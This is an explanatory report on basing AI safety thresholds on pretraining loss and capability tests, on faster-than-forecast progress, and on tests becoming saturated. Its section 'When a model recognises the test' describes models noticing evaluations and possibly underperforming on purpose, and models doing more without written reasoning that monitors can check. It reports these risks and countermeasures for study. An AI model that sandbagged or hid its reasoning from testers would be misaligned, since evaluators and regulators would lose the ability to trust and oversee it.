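In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers go back to the most predictable quantity, pretraining loss, to compare models and base shared safety standards on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Each lab would adopt limits on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

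Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Nearly seven years after his paper on scaling laws, he still called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve. He also saw drawbacks to using loss as a limit, since it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more from reinforcement learning. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

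A further difficulty is that scaling laws don't predict how fast a company will increase its compute or improve its methods, so loss can start to fall faster without contradicting them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's own figures to plot the loss of 13 of its models on a private collection of code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

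Broad measures of capability showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. A regulator who watched only the loss would have expected a burst of new ability in 2026 that the general indices didn't show, and would have missed the earlier burst between GPT-4o and o3.

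### When a model recognises the test

All these schedules assume that a test brings out what a model can do. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly and stay under the threshold, and a developer who sees only the score can't tell whether it is holding back or lacks the skill. In some of Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test, though noticing a test doesn't mean a model will fail it on purpose.

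Testers can look for such remarks in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. As models learn to do more without writing anything down, this works less well and test results become harder to trust. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can do with no written reasoning. The answer was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide range of 8 minutes to an hour because the model solved nearly all the tasks available. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so the ability arrived years ahead of the trend.

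A developer can make it harder for a model to hold back by training a copy of it on the dangerous task itself. The developer can also compare the model's score with the trend from smaller related models, and look more closely if the score is far lower than expected. Smooth curves are useful for this check, but with errors of half a year or more, it will catch only large shortfalls.

### Is testing at intervals good enough?

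The best argument for such a framework comes from April, when Anthropic's testing found a jump in Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits that nobody had forecast, and the company held the model back. A framework doesn't have to predict a jump if testing can detect it before the public gets access. Most of the measured trends are also steady enough to be useful, and the breaks in the cyber trend amounted to months of progress, whereas a true discontinuity could have amounted to years.

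That defence works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test, and only while the tests are hard enough. AISI's longest cyber task took people 12 hours, and once Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more, the set could no longer show how far past any threshold the next model was. The institute had to build Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra has now also beaten on every attempt. If each new test lasts only one or two generations of models, test developers have to keep up with model developers on far less money.

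Intervals between tests would be safer if companies measured them in time as well as compute, and based the safety margin on the largest past surprise instead of the average rate of progress. The cyber evidence suggests a margin of at least seven months, and the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate was 13. Few companies could hold a model back that long while a competitor releases its own. A company's schedule also doesn't control how people use models made by other developers. Many of the attackers the NCSC described in November were running open models, which developers can't withdraw if a later test shows they are dangerous.
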